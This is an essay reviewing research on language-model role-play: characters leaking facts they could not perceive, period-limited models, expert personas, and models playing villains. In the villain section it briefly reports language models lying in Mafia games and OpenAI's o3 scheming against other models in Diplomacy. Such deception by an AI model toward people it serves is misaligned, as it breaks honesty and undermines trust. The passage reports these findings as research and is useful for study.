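Zhang added two checks. The first used scenes where the character could hear and understand the speech, to test whether a model passes on facts when it should. For the second, Zhang asked the model in a separate prompt, outside the role-play, whether the character could hear and understand what was said.

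### How often the characters leaked

The first study tested 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 288 scenes. Each model had at most 40 billion parameters. When the speech was in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish and the record listed only the languages the character spoke, net use averaged 67 points. When the speech was in English but the record marked it as inaudible, net use averaged 72. Every model scored above 45 points in both conditions. Replacing the speech with noise reduced mentions of the hidden fact to 0.3%, so the models were taking it from the speech.

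Ten of the 11 models correctly stated, in at least 87% of the foreign-language scenes, that the character couldn't understand what was said. In the scenes where models stated this correctly, net use was still 68 points, about the same as overall. Two models often misread the mark for inaudible speech, which explains part of their leaking but not the other nine models' results. Some replies stated the limit and then leaked the content anyway: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

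Net use was 82 points when the companion asked what the speakers had said, and about 50 when the companion asked what to do next. In a second study, leaked facts also affected what characters did. When characters played by four of the models chose between two places to search, changing the hidden fact to favor one place made the characters 49 to 63 points more likely to choose it. The second study also found leaks of private messages (72 points) and of actions that the character couldn't see (61 points).

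Five of the six proprietary models Zhang tested rarely leaked. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point, Claude Opus 5.5 at or below 5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at or below 9. They still passed on about 99% of the facts their characters were allowed to know, so they weren't simply refusing to talk. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked at 26 points when the record only listed languages, but at 3 points with more reasoning effort. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the large open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro leaked at 71 points for foreign speech and 78 for unheard speech.

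### The same limits in a different format

Some of the models that behaved well did so only with a particular prompt. Gemma-4-31B never leaked unheard speech in the second study's format when the companion asked for the content. When Zhang changed only the layout of the scene record, the model's net use rose from 0 to 62 points, and from 0 to 96 on a fresh set of scenes. Changing only the character's description raised Qwen3.8-27B's net use from 9 to 68.

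Zhang also changed the layout, the character description, the general instructions and the companion's question all at once. This raised the average for the open-weight models from 64 to 97 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1. The character's access to the speech was the same in every format. A low score in one format is therefore weak evidence that a model can keep a secret in general, although four proprietary models kept it in both formats.

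### Writing as the character and writing as the author

A model might leak because it continues the scene from an all-seeing point of view, even when the prompt tells it to be the character. Zhang reasoned that, if so, the model should leak about as much when told to be the character as when told to write the character's line as the scene's author. Study 3 compared the two prompts on the open-weight models, using the direct question about what the speakers had said.

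| The model writes as | Net use, speech not understood | Net use, speech not heard | Use of permitted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character | 82 | 87 | 88% |
| The scene's author | 76 | 81 | 84% |
| A narrator describing the scene | 95 | 97 | 98% |

The last row isn't an error by the models, because a narrator may tell the reader what the characters missed, but it shows that the models had the information. An author should keep such information out of the character's line, and the models mostly didn't. Making the model the author instead of the character reduced leaks by only 6 points. Zhang also added a rule to the role-play prompt that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand. This reduced leaks by about 20 points, but characters also withheld more of what they were allowed to say.

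These results fit the idea that a model is never simply the character. The prompt "You are Panam" doesn't limit the model to what Panam has heard, and the model uses the whole scene to write her line. Zhang suggests that models learned this from fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and reports things the characters missed. That could explain why a model works from the whole scene, but it explains the leak less well, because a competent novelist who translates the Spanish for the reader doesn't then have the character repeat it.

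Another possibility is that the model is answering the question and largely ignoring the role. Post-training probably rewards a chat model for finding answers in the text it is given, and the scene record contains the answer to the companion's question. The author and character prompts would then leak equally, without the model taking an author's position. Net use is lower when the companion asks what to do next, which gives this explanation some support, but 50 points is still a lot of leaking when the companion hasn't asked for the fact.

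Study 3 doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because it compared only what the models wrote. Researchers have probed the internal activity of the chess model Maia-2, and a similar study of a role-playing model could test whether it represents what the character knows separately from what the model knows while it writes the reply. A correct answer to a separate question doesn't show that the model does this while writing.

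The closest evidence comes from models that write out their reasoning first. GLM-4.7-Flash sometimes wrote that two people were gossiping "in a language he doesn't understand", then had the character say where the wallet was. The limit was in its written reasoning, but the model didn't apply it. However, written reasoning isn't a full record of what a network computes. Writing out reasoning also didn't help much overall. Across seven models, it barely changed leaks of foreign speech, and most of the improvement for unheard speech came from Qwen3.8-27B, where leaks fell from 73 to 18 points.

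### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

The secret in these scenes is in the prompt, so a game developer can remove it. Zhang had a program replace each event the character couldn't perceive with what the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Average net use of the secret fell from 61 points to zero, and characters passed on permitted facts as often as before.

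Developers can't withhold knowledge by leaving it out of the prompt if the model gained it in training and holds it in its *weights*, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A model playing Julius Caesar was trained on text about Caesar's murder and about computers. In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to train characters to profess ignorance, so that an ancient Roman, for instance, wouldn't write Python. They trained a separate copy of a small model for each of nine characters, including Caesar, Beethoven and Hermione Granger, on scenes that GPT-3.5 had written from their biographies. They added a few "protective scenes", in which someone keeps asking about things outside the character's world and the character is baffled.

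After training on a small set of these scenes, the characters professed ignorance when asked new questions of this kind. Shao and colleagues call this both forgetting and pretending to be unaware. Pretending seems the better description, since the scenes train the character's answer without deleting the fact from the model.

It is harder to keep a character ignorant of its own future. In *TimeChara*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024) had models play characters from four series of novels at a particular moment in the story. For example, they might ask a first-year Harry Potter how he felt about taking the flying car to school, which he does in his second year. They told the models in the prompt not to mention anything after the chosen moment. GPT-4o's answers to such questions were consistent with that moment only 46% of the time, and none of the standard prompting methods got any model above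 51%.

Ahn and colleagues then added a step in which the model first identified the book and chapter of the event. If the event was in the character's future, the program added a note telling the model not to answer. GPT-4o's score rose to 94.5%, so it could hold back once it was told that the event hadn't happened yet. GPT-3.5's score rose only from 29% to 47.5%. The GPT-4 model that judged the characters gave slightly lower marks for personality to those who said they didn't know, and seemed to score characters higher when they told everything. If developers trained models on ratings like these, they would be rewarding characters for revealing things they couldn't know.

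A model can sometimes work out the limit of a character's knowledge but fail to keep to it. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 40 characters from five cultural regions. They first asked whether the character knew about a modern invention or a person outside the character's world. In a separate run, they asked a factual question about the same invention or person, with "I cannot answer that question" as one of five options. A model playing Shakespeare might deny knowing Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in *The Queen's Gambit*, and then correctly answer that the custodian Mr. Shaibel taught her to play.

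GPT-4o recognised the character's limit 91% of the time but declined to answer only 19% of the factual questions. Gemini-3.5-Flash did better, at 94% and 64%. When GPT-5.5 recognised a limit, it still broke it in 4.5% of cases involving modern inventions and 88% of cases involving people from outside the character's world. Han and colleagues suggest that specific facts about people are harder to suppress. The wording may also matter. "What do you usually do when your smartphone battery dies?" is clearly addressed to Shakespeare, but "Who taught Beth Harmon how to play chess?" reads like a quiz question, and a model could easily answer it as one.

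Suppressing everything the model learned in training would go too far, because much of what the character should know also comes from that training. Hiccup, the hero of *How to Train Your Dragon*, has to know about dragons even though he should know nothing about Hogwarts. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*, Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024) removed identifying names from their prompts so that GPT-3.5 couldn't draw on what it had learned about the stories. The share of its claims that were factually supported fell from 0.72 to 0.56.

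### Models that never read about the future

Some researchers avoid the problem by training a new model only on text from before a chosen year. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, write that commercial models "cannot forget", and compare them to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement who can't un-know the war that followed. Their Ranke-4B models have cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918. *TimeCapsule* (2026), whose model was trained only on texts from 1800 to 1875, argues that an authentic simulation of the past must be "structurally incapable of knowing the present". A model with a 1913 cutoff doesn't have to feign ignorance of the First World War when it plays a character from 1913, because the model, as the character's effective author, has no information about the war.

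In practice, some later knowledge gets in through the training data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931. An earlier version knew that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, and the larger one knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such knowledge can get in when an old document has the wrong date or includes a later editor's introduction. Post-training is another source of modern influence, because Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to judge talkie's answers, and the earlier version spoke in listicles after this training.

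Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured such leaks by asking several period models about historical events. Even by the more lenient of two standards, the models showed knowledge of at most 0.9% of events after their cutoffs. By the same standard, they also showed limited knowledge of earlier events, with the best version of the 1913 model at about 20% and talkie at 53%. Luo and colleagues traced two of their own model's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running publications that the archive had dated by their first year.

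Period models also help separate what a model knows from what it can work out, because the people who wrote their training text couldn't have supplied answers that depend on later inventions. Levine and colleagues showed talkie some Python programs, including one that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places. Talkie wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. No author from before 1931 had written Python, so talkie had to apply a general idea, that subtraction undoes addition, in a new setting. However, all its correct programs were one-liners or small changes to the examples, and many people in 1930 could probably have made the same change if shown the encoder.

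A model that knows nothing about the present can still imitate the past poorly. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 866 questions about English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Some questions asked for a passage that a particular kind of writer might have produced at the time. On these writing tasks, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and the chat version of talkie scored 32.9, on a scale where genuine passages averaged 90. Talkie did better than the other open-weight models at assigning high probability to answers that people of the period had written. The writing scores don't isolate the effect of talkie's cutoff, because talkie is also fairly small and had much less training.

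The modern models mostly failed by exaggerating the period. They put "thee" and "thou" into nineteenth-century dialogue where nobody would have said them, and they made female characters exceptionally pious. Reasoning models could usually identify their own weak answers as worse than the genuine ones when shown both. Underwood and colleagues therefore think the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that reason more about what they write, rather than from models trained without knowledge of later history. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) had already called training from scratch an expensive, brute-force solution.

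### Knowing more than the character

A novelist knows more than the characters do. The author of the dinner-party story may know from the first page who the poisoner is, but the story works only if the guests don't. So it isn't a fault that a model understands the Spanish sentence. GPT-6 Sol could translate such sentences as well as the models that leaked, yet it almost never let the character repeat them. The leaking models lack a novelist's ability to write dialogue for a character who knows less than the writer does.

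When a model lacks this ability, what its character knows depends more on the prompt and the weights than on the stated level. In Zhang's scenes, this doesn't make the character know more than the human author, since whoever wrote the mechanics' line knew where the mirror was. But a model playing Shakespeare can draw on more facts from its weights than any one novelist knows, although recalling a fact doesn't require the character to work anything out.

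## Geniuses and experts on request

Users often ask a model to play someone brilliant, such as a world-class mathematician or the finest mind in Europe. Such a character is meant to be at least as capable as the model, so the model doesn't have to hold back to play the part. On the author's-level view, the character will reason about as well as the people who write genius characters. On the model's-level view, it can reason as well as the model at its best, but no better, however the prompt describes it.

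The description could help under both views, since a model may perform below either limit when nobody has asked it to be clever. How much it helps seems to depend on whether the model is a base model or an assistant.

### How a base model infers who is writing

Janus's story of the user who got a smart answer by asking how a super-smart AI would reply dates from the time of base models, which may continue a prompt containing a question without trying to answer it. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) explained why such wording could matter. The probabilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, cover every way anyone might continue a prompt, so Reynolds and McDonell compared it to "a superposition of authors". This is the same idea as the averaging formula. A good prompt lowers the probability of authors the user doesn't want.

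They suggested putting a moral question to Mahatma Gandhi or Ayn Rand instead of listing what a good answer should contain. They also suggested a story about an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds the person most qualified to answer a question. In their example, the question is how to align advanced AI, and the machine chooses Elon Musk. The narrator is surprised, having expected a philosopher or a computer scientist. A famous name is a natural choice for a story, even if someone else would give a better answer.

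Reynolds and McDonell measured the effect of a flattering description on translation from French to English. They used the BLEU score, which is higher when a machine's translation shares more words and phrases with a human one. With OpenAI's original prompt and no examples, a smaller version of GPT-3 scored 15.9 and a larger one 18.7. When the prompt introduced a "masterful French translator" who translates flawlessly, the scores rose to 26.5 and 32.9.

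Most of this gain didn't come from describing the translator as a master. A prompt that only labelled the two lines "French" and "English" scored 23.5 with the smaller model and 33.3 with the larger, so the master translator prompt added three points for the smaller model and nothing for the larger. The original prompt did badly largely because GPT-3 often wrote another French sentence or a row of blanks instead of attempting a translation.

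Computer code gives better evidence that the apparent quality of the author matters. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a GPT model further trained on public code. The researchers wrote solutions to 30 programming problems, each with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one count. They then gave Codex a new problem preceded by three others with either correct or buggy solutions, and tested the code it wrote.

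Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after correct ones, so the bugs apparently changed what kind of programmer's work it was continuing. The researchers doubted that unfamiliar input explained much of the difference, because the training data contained plenty of poor code. An instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

The averaging formula can explain why three examples outweigh an instruction. Suppose careful programmers leave a subtle bug in 5% of short functions and careless ones in 40%, and both types are equally common. Each buggy function multiplies the odds of a careless author by eight, so three of them raise the odds to 512 to 1. An ideal imitator would then write correct code about 60% of the time, as careless programmers do, compared with 78% after no examples and 88% after three correct ones. A comment asking for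 correct code barely changes the odds, because a careless programmer's file could easily include one.

The gap between the two kinds of prompt grew with the size of the model. A small network may not detect a subtle bug, and then it can't use the bug as a clue to the author. But *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models also wrote more correct code after the buggy examples than smaller ones. The careless programmer implied by the prompt therefore became more competent when a better model played the part. This doesn't settle who the effective author is, because the smaller models may have been worse than careless human programmers. In that case, imitating those programmers more accurately would mean writing better code.

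Codex also performed below its ability when the prompt contained no examples. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* suggests labelling the training code by quality and then asking for high-quality code. According to the averaging formula, an ideal imitator would then reach the level of the good programmers but not pass it. Since most people find it hard to write code without bugs, the paper also suggests filtering the code with automatic checks or training the model on people's ratings of its output.

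A base model's mistakes don't always reflect a guess about the author. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) tested newer code models on known bugs and their fixes. The models wrote the buggy version much more often, although their training data contained more of the fixes overall. Yet one measure based on the probabilities the models gave each version consistently favored the fix. A model can therefore write worse text than its own probabilities suggest, even without a careless character to imitate.

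### Expert roles given to assistants

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, ran an early test on a post-trained model, Vicuna-13B. They used MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from school level to professional exams, and asked the model which answer it would choose if it were a particular kind of expert. It did best as an expert in the subject being tested, less well as an expert in a related subject, and worst as an expert in an unrelated one.

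These results show that the role can matter, but not that an expert role is better than no role. Salewski and colleagues compared the experts with neutral characters such as "student" and "average person", but never tested the model without a character. The model could have answered just as well with no role, and done worse only when told it was an expert in the wrong field. The expert role also made no clear difference in subjects where Vicuna scored close to chance, such as high school macroeconomics. Both views predict this, because calling a model an economist doesn't give it a method it lacks.

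In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles, from lawyer to mother, on nine models with 2,410 MMLU questions. None of the roles did significantly better than a prompt without a role, and some did worse. A role that matched the subject of the question, such as a lawyer answering a law question, beat one that didn't by only 0.4 percentage points.

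Zheng and colleagues also found that choosing the best role for each question afterwards would have raised the scores considerably. Chance could produce this gain even if no question has an ideal expert. If a model had a 2% chance of getting a hard question right regardless of role, at least one of 162 independent tries would succeed 96% of the time. In line with this, the methods they used to choose a role in advance did little better than choosing at random, and for one model they did worse.

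Later work has found some benefits, but not consistent ones. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks involving facts, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks when it played an expert in the general topic of each question, such as ancient history. But when Gemma-2-27B played narrower specialists, such as an expert in Minoan civilization, it got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on half as many.

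Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, which lowered performance by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. If a detail like "Your favorite color is green" can lower performance that much, a small change after "You are an expert in geometry" is weak evidence that the model is responding to the expertise.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that overall accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a very short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. In one example from another test, Mistral-7B had to give the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a role, it correctly answered 35/36. As a mathematics expert, it counted nine ways to roll less than 3, when there is only one. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role may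 make the model focus more on following instructions and less on recalling facts.

On open-ended tasks, roles improved the scores in five of eight categories, including writing and information extraction. The writing expert's email to a supervisor, for instance, had a subject line and three specific requests for feedback. Hu and colleagues say the science expert role adds no factual knowledge but leads to a more structured answer, which the language model doing the grading scores higher.

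*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports separate scores for depth of expertise, clarity and accuracy. A general expert role raised the average score for depth from 3.64 to 3.82 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72, while accuracy stayed at about 4.05. Roles chosen to match the question scored up to 3.92 for depth but about 4.00 for accuracy. The characters seemed more expert but were no more accurate.

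Depth can still be useful. In another experiment, Salewski and colleagues had ChatGPT describe bird species and car models as an ornithologist and as a car mechanic, and a separate program used the descriptions to identify photographs. The relevant expert's descriptions worked about twice as well as the other's, and tended to mention more of the features that distinguish one species or model from another. ChatGPT evidently had this knowledge in both roles, but the role affected whether it used the knowledge in its descriptions.

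The most recent evidence is also mixed. *Cognitive Enhancement* (2026) reports that role-play prompts helped the small model Qwen3-4B in most of the cases examined but lowered its score in several subjects. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations and describes the effects on accuracy as often small, uneven and hard to predict.

### Why an assistant gains little from the role

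A description that helps a base model may do little for an assistant, as the example of the careful and careless crime writers shows. With a base model, a better prompt could raise the detective's accuracy from 60% to 84%. Suppose post-training has already had the same effect as giving the careful type a weight of 0.98. The detective is then right 88.8% of the time without being described as a genius, and a better description could add at most 1.2 points, bringing her to the careful writers' 90%.

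Post-training can also make a model more capable than the careful writers, but the word "expert" still gives it little information about what the user wants, because developers have already trained the assistant to answer as well as it can. Luz de Araujo and colleagues argue that models should behave this way, answering competently without a special request.

A role can still help when it is unclear what the user wants. A question about a headache could call for one reassuring sentence or a list of possible causes, and "You are a neurologist" makes the list more likely. A multiple-choice question has only one right answer, so there is less for the role to clarify. This fits the tests, in which expert roles mostly changed the depth and style of answers and improved accuracy little or not at all.

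Extra text in a prompt may also help for reasons unrelated to the character. Hu and colleagues tested two models that learned to reason from the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Every role, relevant or not, improved the models' scores on reasoning, coding and science. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the longer prompt, which seems to trigger more step-by-step reasoning. Without a comparison role from an unrelated field, the improvement would have seemed to come from the expert role.

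### One instructor played by eight models

To find out whether the model limits a brilliant character, researchers need to keep the character the same and change the model. Ku (2026) did this in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* while studying a different question, whether prompts affect scores on the LSAT, the American law school admission test of logical reasoning and reading. In one condition, eight models played an LSAT instructor with a perfect score of 180. In another, they saw only the question and a request for the answer. The table shows how many of 1,037 questions from ten earlier tests they got right.

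| Model | No role | Instructor with a perfect 180 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 96.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% |

The instructor's score depended almost entirely on which model played the part. With the same prompt, scores ranged from 57.9% to 98.6% across models, and no model's score as the instructor was more than 1.5 points from its score without a role. Some models might have seen these questions in training, so Ku also used a 77-question test from April 2025, after all the models' training data ended. As the instructor, DeepSeek-R1 answered every question on that test correctly, while the smallest model answered 50.6% correctly.

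Ku's prompt also told the instructor how to reason, for instance by identifying the premises and eliminating each wrong answer. It is unlikely that this method helped and the role did equal harm across all eight models, and a third prompt that asked only for the letter of the answer gave similar results. Letting the model think before answering mattered more. When Ku turned thinking off in the two models where this was possible, accuracy fell by up to 8 points.

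Developers trained the two weakest models to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and both reproduce its format and style. One question contains an argument that treats playing cards as paper currency. DeepSeek-R1 noticed that this assumes the cards were made of paper. The smallest model had learned to write like DeepSeek-R1 but could not reason as well. It missed the assumption and instead chose one about whether playing cards were available in Massachusetts before 1690.

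Ku's results are good evidence that a model can't play a character above its own level, which both sides of the dispute can accept, but much weaker evidence that a character can exceed its human authors. Some people get a perfect 180, including the expert who reviewed the explanations Ku used in another experiment, and a model that imitated them perfectly would score 180 too. If the best test-takers count as authors, even an instructor with a perfect score stays within the authors' level. The strongest models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so they didn't learn only by imitation.

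### A test for a fictional genius

A decisive test would use problems that the model can solve and the human authors can't. Suppose crime writers solve 40% of a new set of mysteries, and three models solve 20%, 40% and 80% when given them as plain puzzles. Researchers then give every model the same story about a brilliant detective and have it write her solution to each mystery. The table shows the highest score she could get under each view.

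| | Weak model | Middling model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain puzzle | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Detective, on the author's-level view | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Detective, on the model's-level view | 20% | 40% | 80% |

Only the strong model's score can distinguish between the two views. If its detective solved 75% of the mysteries, the crime writers could not be limiting her. A score near 40% would be harder to interpret, because the strong model might fail to use its full ability in a story for some other reason. Researchers could then check whether the detective made the same mistakes as the crime writers.

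The mysteries would need to be new, and someone other than the model would have to write the clues, because a model that invents its own case can make it easy to solve. The crime writers should have plenty of time and be free to look things up. Researchers should also test a base model at a temperature of 1 and avoid any hint that a superhuman AI wrote the story, so that the model imitates only human authors.

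No published study appears to have tested a fictional genius in this way. Researchers have measured how well successive models solve mysteries, which would fill in the first row of the table. On average, people solve 47% of the detective puzzles in *True Detective* (2022), and the ten best human solvers get about 80% to 90% right. GPT-3.5 did little better than guessing. GPT-4 solved fewer than 40%, according to *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025), but 83% when it also received a correct line of reasoning. So GPT-4 could usually name the culprit once someone had supplied the inferences, which a novelist has to work out when writing a detective.

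By the end of 2025, models had overtaken most people at a similar task. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) adapted a tabletop game in which players receive evidence in stages and answer questions in their own words. Over nine months of 2025, models rose from the bottom quarter of the human comparison group to about the top 5%. About half of this improvement came steadily with successive models, and the rest came with the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models had an advantage early in a case, when there was little evidence, but performance fell in longer cases.

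These studies test whether a model can solve a mystery, but not whether it can still do so while writing a brilliant detective. None of Leelawat and Griffin's three research questions is about playing a character. The prompts printed in *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026) for *True Detective* and another set of murder mysteries simply ask the model to choose the best answer. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* studies detective fiction written by models, but it focuses on the quality of the stories.

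Scores for the detective and for the crime writers themselves are still missing. Leelawat and Griffin's cases would be a reasonable place to start, because human players have already attempted them and the best models do better than most of those players. Researchers could have each model write the detective's closing speech for a case and grade the speech with the same scoring system. They could also give the cases to crime writers who have never seen them.

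## Villains played by models trained to be helpful

Playing a genius may require an inference that neither the author nor the model can make. Most villains don't need one, though a villain with a plan to take over the world might. Iago ruins Othello with a handkerchief and some hints, and a model trained on the play and centuries of commentary has plenty of material on how he does it. If the model still plays schemers badly, a lack of knowledge is probably not the cause. Post-training is a more likely cause, because it rewards the model for being helpful, honest and considerate, which a convincing villain is not.

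### Four levels of morality

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models play characters from novels. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the characters into four levels: moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains who set out to do harm. Jean Valjean, the reformed convict in *Les Misérables*, is a paragon, and Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel young king from *Game of Thrones*, is a villain. Villains made up only 2.6% of the full collection, so the researchers built a test set with 200 characters from each level.

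They gave 18 models the character's profile, a scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor. Language models then judged each performance, looking for words, thoughts or actions that didn't fit the profile and rating each lapse from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*M* + 0.15*T*

where *D* is the total of these deductions, *M* is the largest single one, and *T* is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for the extra chances to slip up in a long scene.

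Average scores fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the second and third levels, so models had more trouble moving from flawed goodness to selfishness than from selfishness to malice. The total drop of 0.59 equals about one extra point of deductions per character under the formula. GLM-4.6 played villains best, at 2.96, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.75, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.48 and Qwen3-Max came last with 2.33. Letting models reason before responding didn't help.

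Yi and colleagues think safety training causes the problem, citing the poor results of the Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training. But they didn't measure how much safety training each model had, and Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 ranked below every Claude model. In the July 2026 version, they also caution that better prompts might reduce the problem. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

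Among villains, the traits with the highest average penalties included hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52). Yi and colleagues argue that models fail at portraying exactly the traits their training discourages. Their other figures fit this less well. Villains described as loyal had an average penalty of 3.74. Even loyal paragons averaged 3.43, more than manipulative villains (3.39) or cruel ones (3.33). There is no obvious reason for safety training to suppress loyalty. The villain with the highest penalty, John Beecham in *The Alienist*, is violent, paranoid, withdrawn, cruel and melancholy, but his profile doesn't list deceit.

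### Schemers who lose their tempers

In one scene from a fantasy novel, the queen Maeve wants to get into the tower of King Erawan, who is deeply suspicious. The novelist has her change shape and try to seduce him, but he turns her down because she is his brother's wife. When Claude Opus 4.1 played the scene, Maeve called Erawan an "arrogant fool", he threatened to send her back "in pieces", and they ended up shouting. In GLM-4.6's version, Maeve kept smiling and mentioned a memory of home to probe for a weakness.

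The judge deducted 8 points from Claude's Maeve, 5 for giving away the location of a key and 3 for snarling with rage. GLM's Maeve lost 4. If each spoke six times, the formula gives Claude a score of 1.4 and GLM a score of 3.5.

Yi and colleagues describe the typical failure as replacing manipulation with shallow aggression. But Claude's two characters together lost more points for telling the other person too much (9) than for rage and violence (7). It is also doubtful that Erawan should have lost 4 points for revealing family history about his brother, since he mentions his brother in the novel too and is talking to his brother's wife.

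Models' tendency to make villains aggressive does less harm when the character is already aggressive. Francis Begbie, the violent, impulsive thug in *Trainspotting*, had an average penalty of only 1.29.

### Refusal, honesty and skill

A model could refuse outright to play a villain. Yi and colleagues used the actor's instruction partly to distinguish bad acting from refusal, and a model that writes a scene full of threats and shoving has not refused.

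A model could also accept the part and then have the character behave well. In *RoleCDE*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on dilemmas in which a role's values conflict with ordinary morality, such as when making a profit would mean breaking the law. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the role's values in 13% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 59%, and only five models did so more than half the time. However, many of the roles were ordinary people, and GPT-4o had written their values specifically to oppose the moral choice. A model could therefore sometimes make the moral choice and stay in character, for example by having a trade compliance officer report a violation.

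A model's willingness to side with its character doesn't guarantee a good performance either. DeepSeek-V3 took the character's side in 51% of the dilemmas and GLM-4.6 in 42%, but GLM-4.6 played villains much better in Yi and colleagues' test.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave, sets high standards of honesty. But the blogger thezvi notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that Anthropic has a separate term, "performative assertions", for lines spoken while playing a character, so the policy allows Claude to play a liar. Training for honesty might still make Claude worse at playing schemers, because training can have wider effects than its designers intended.

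Models readily say false things in character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and used probes to test whether the model's internal activity marked a statement as true or false. The characters asserted beliefs common in their time that science has since rejected. But training the model further on a character's answers moved these statements only 5% of the way from the model's average for false statements to its average for true ones.

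Darwin isn't lying, though, if he says that light travels through an aether, because he believes it. Playing a liar is harder, since the model has to keep track separately of what the character believes, what she says and what she wants the other person to conclude. Many of the models in Zhang's game scenes couldn't make a character withhold even one fact.

Language models can deceive. In the party game *Mafia*, a hidden minority of players lies to the rest. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compares 35 games played by language models with games played by people, and concludes that the models were better at lying in conversation. The online publication Every reported that in the board game Diplomacy, OpenAI's o3 schemed against other models, while Claude often chose peace over winning. So a model's inclination to scheme may matter as much as its skill when it plays a cunning villain.

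But deceiving another player is different from portraying a deceiver. A liar in Mafia does well if nobody notices the lie, whereas a novelist usually wants the reader to notice what the victim misses. Models seem weaker at this kind of concealment even in stories without a villain. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) reports fewer mysterious or confusing characters in stories by models than in those by people, though its focus on protagonists might explain the difference. A survey, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), cites a finding that characters written by models tend to have transparent motives whatever the model's size. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) reports that relationships between characters are also much more positive in models' stories than in human ones.

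A schemer whose motives are obvious is unconvincing. If larger models also play schemers this way, the cause is probably a habit from training rather than a lack of ability.

### The same model before and after preference training

Testing one model at several stages of its post-training gives better evidence about the cause. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, using OLMo because its developers release the intermediate versions. The first version was trained on example answers. The second also had *preference training*, in which a model sees pairs of answers and learns to favor the one raters preferred. The third added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

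Jun and colleagues counted a scene as immoral if at least two of its three characters were immoral, and used GPT-4o as the judge.

| OLMo after | Fidelity to profile, moral scenes | Fidelity to profile, immoral scenes | Story quality, immoral scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 15.9 | 13.4 | 26.7 |
| Preference training | 16.7 | 7.0 | 40.0 |
| Reward for checkable results | 15.2 | 7.6 | 42.7 |

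Preference training roughly halved the model's fidelity to the characters in immoral scenes and slightly raised it in moral ones. The immoral scenes still became much better stories, so a general decline in the model's writing doesn't explain the less faithful villains.

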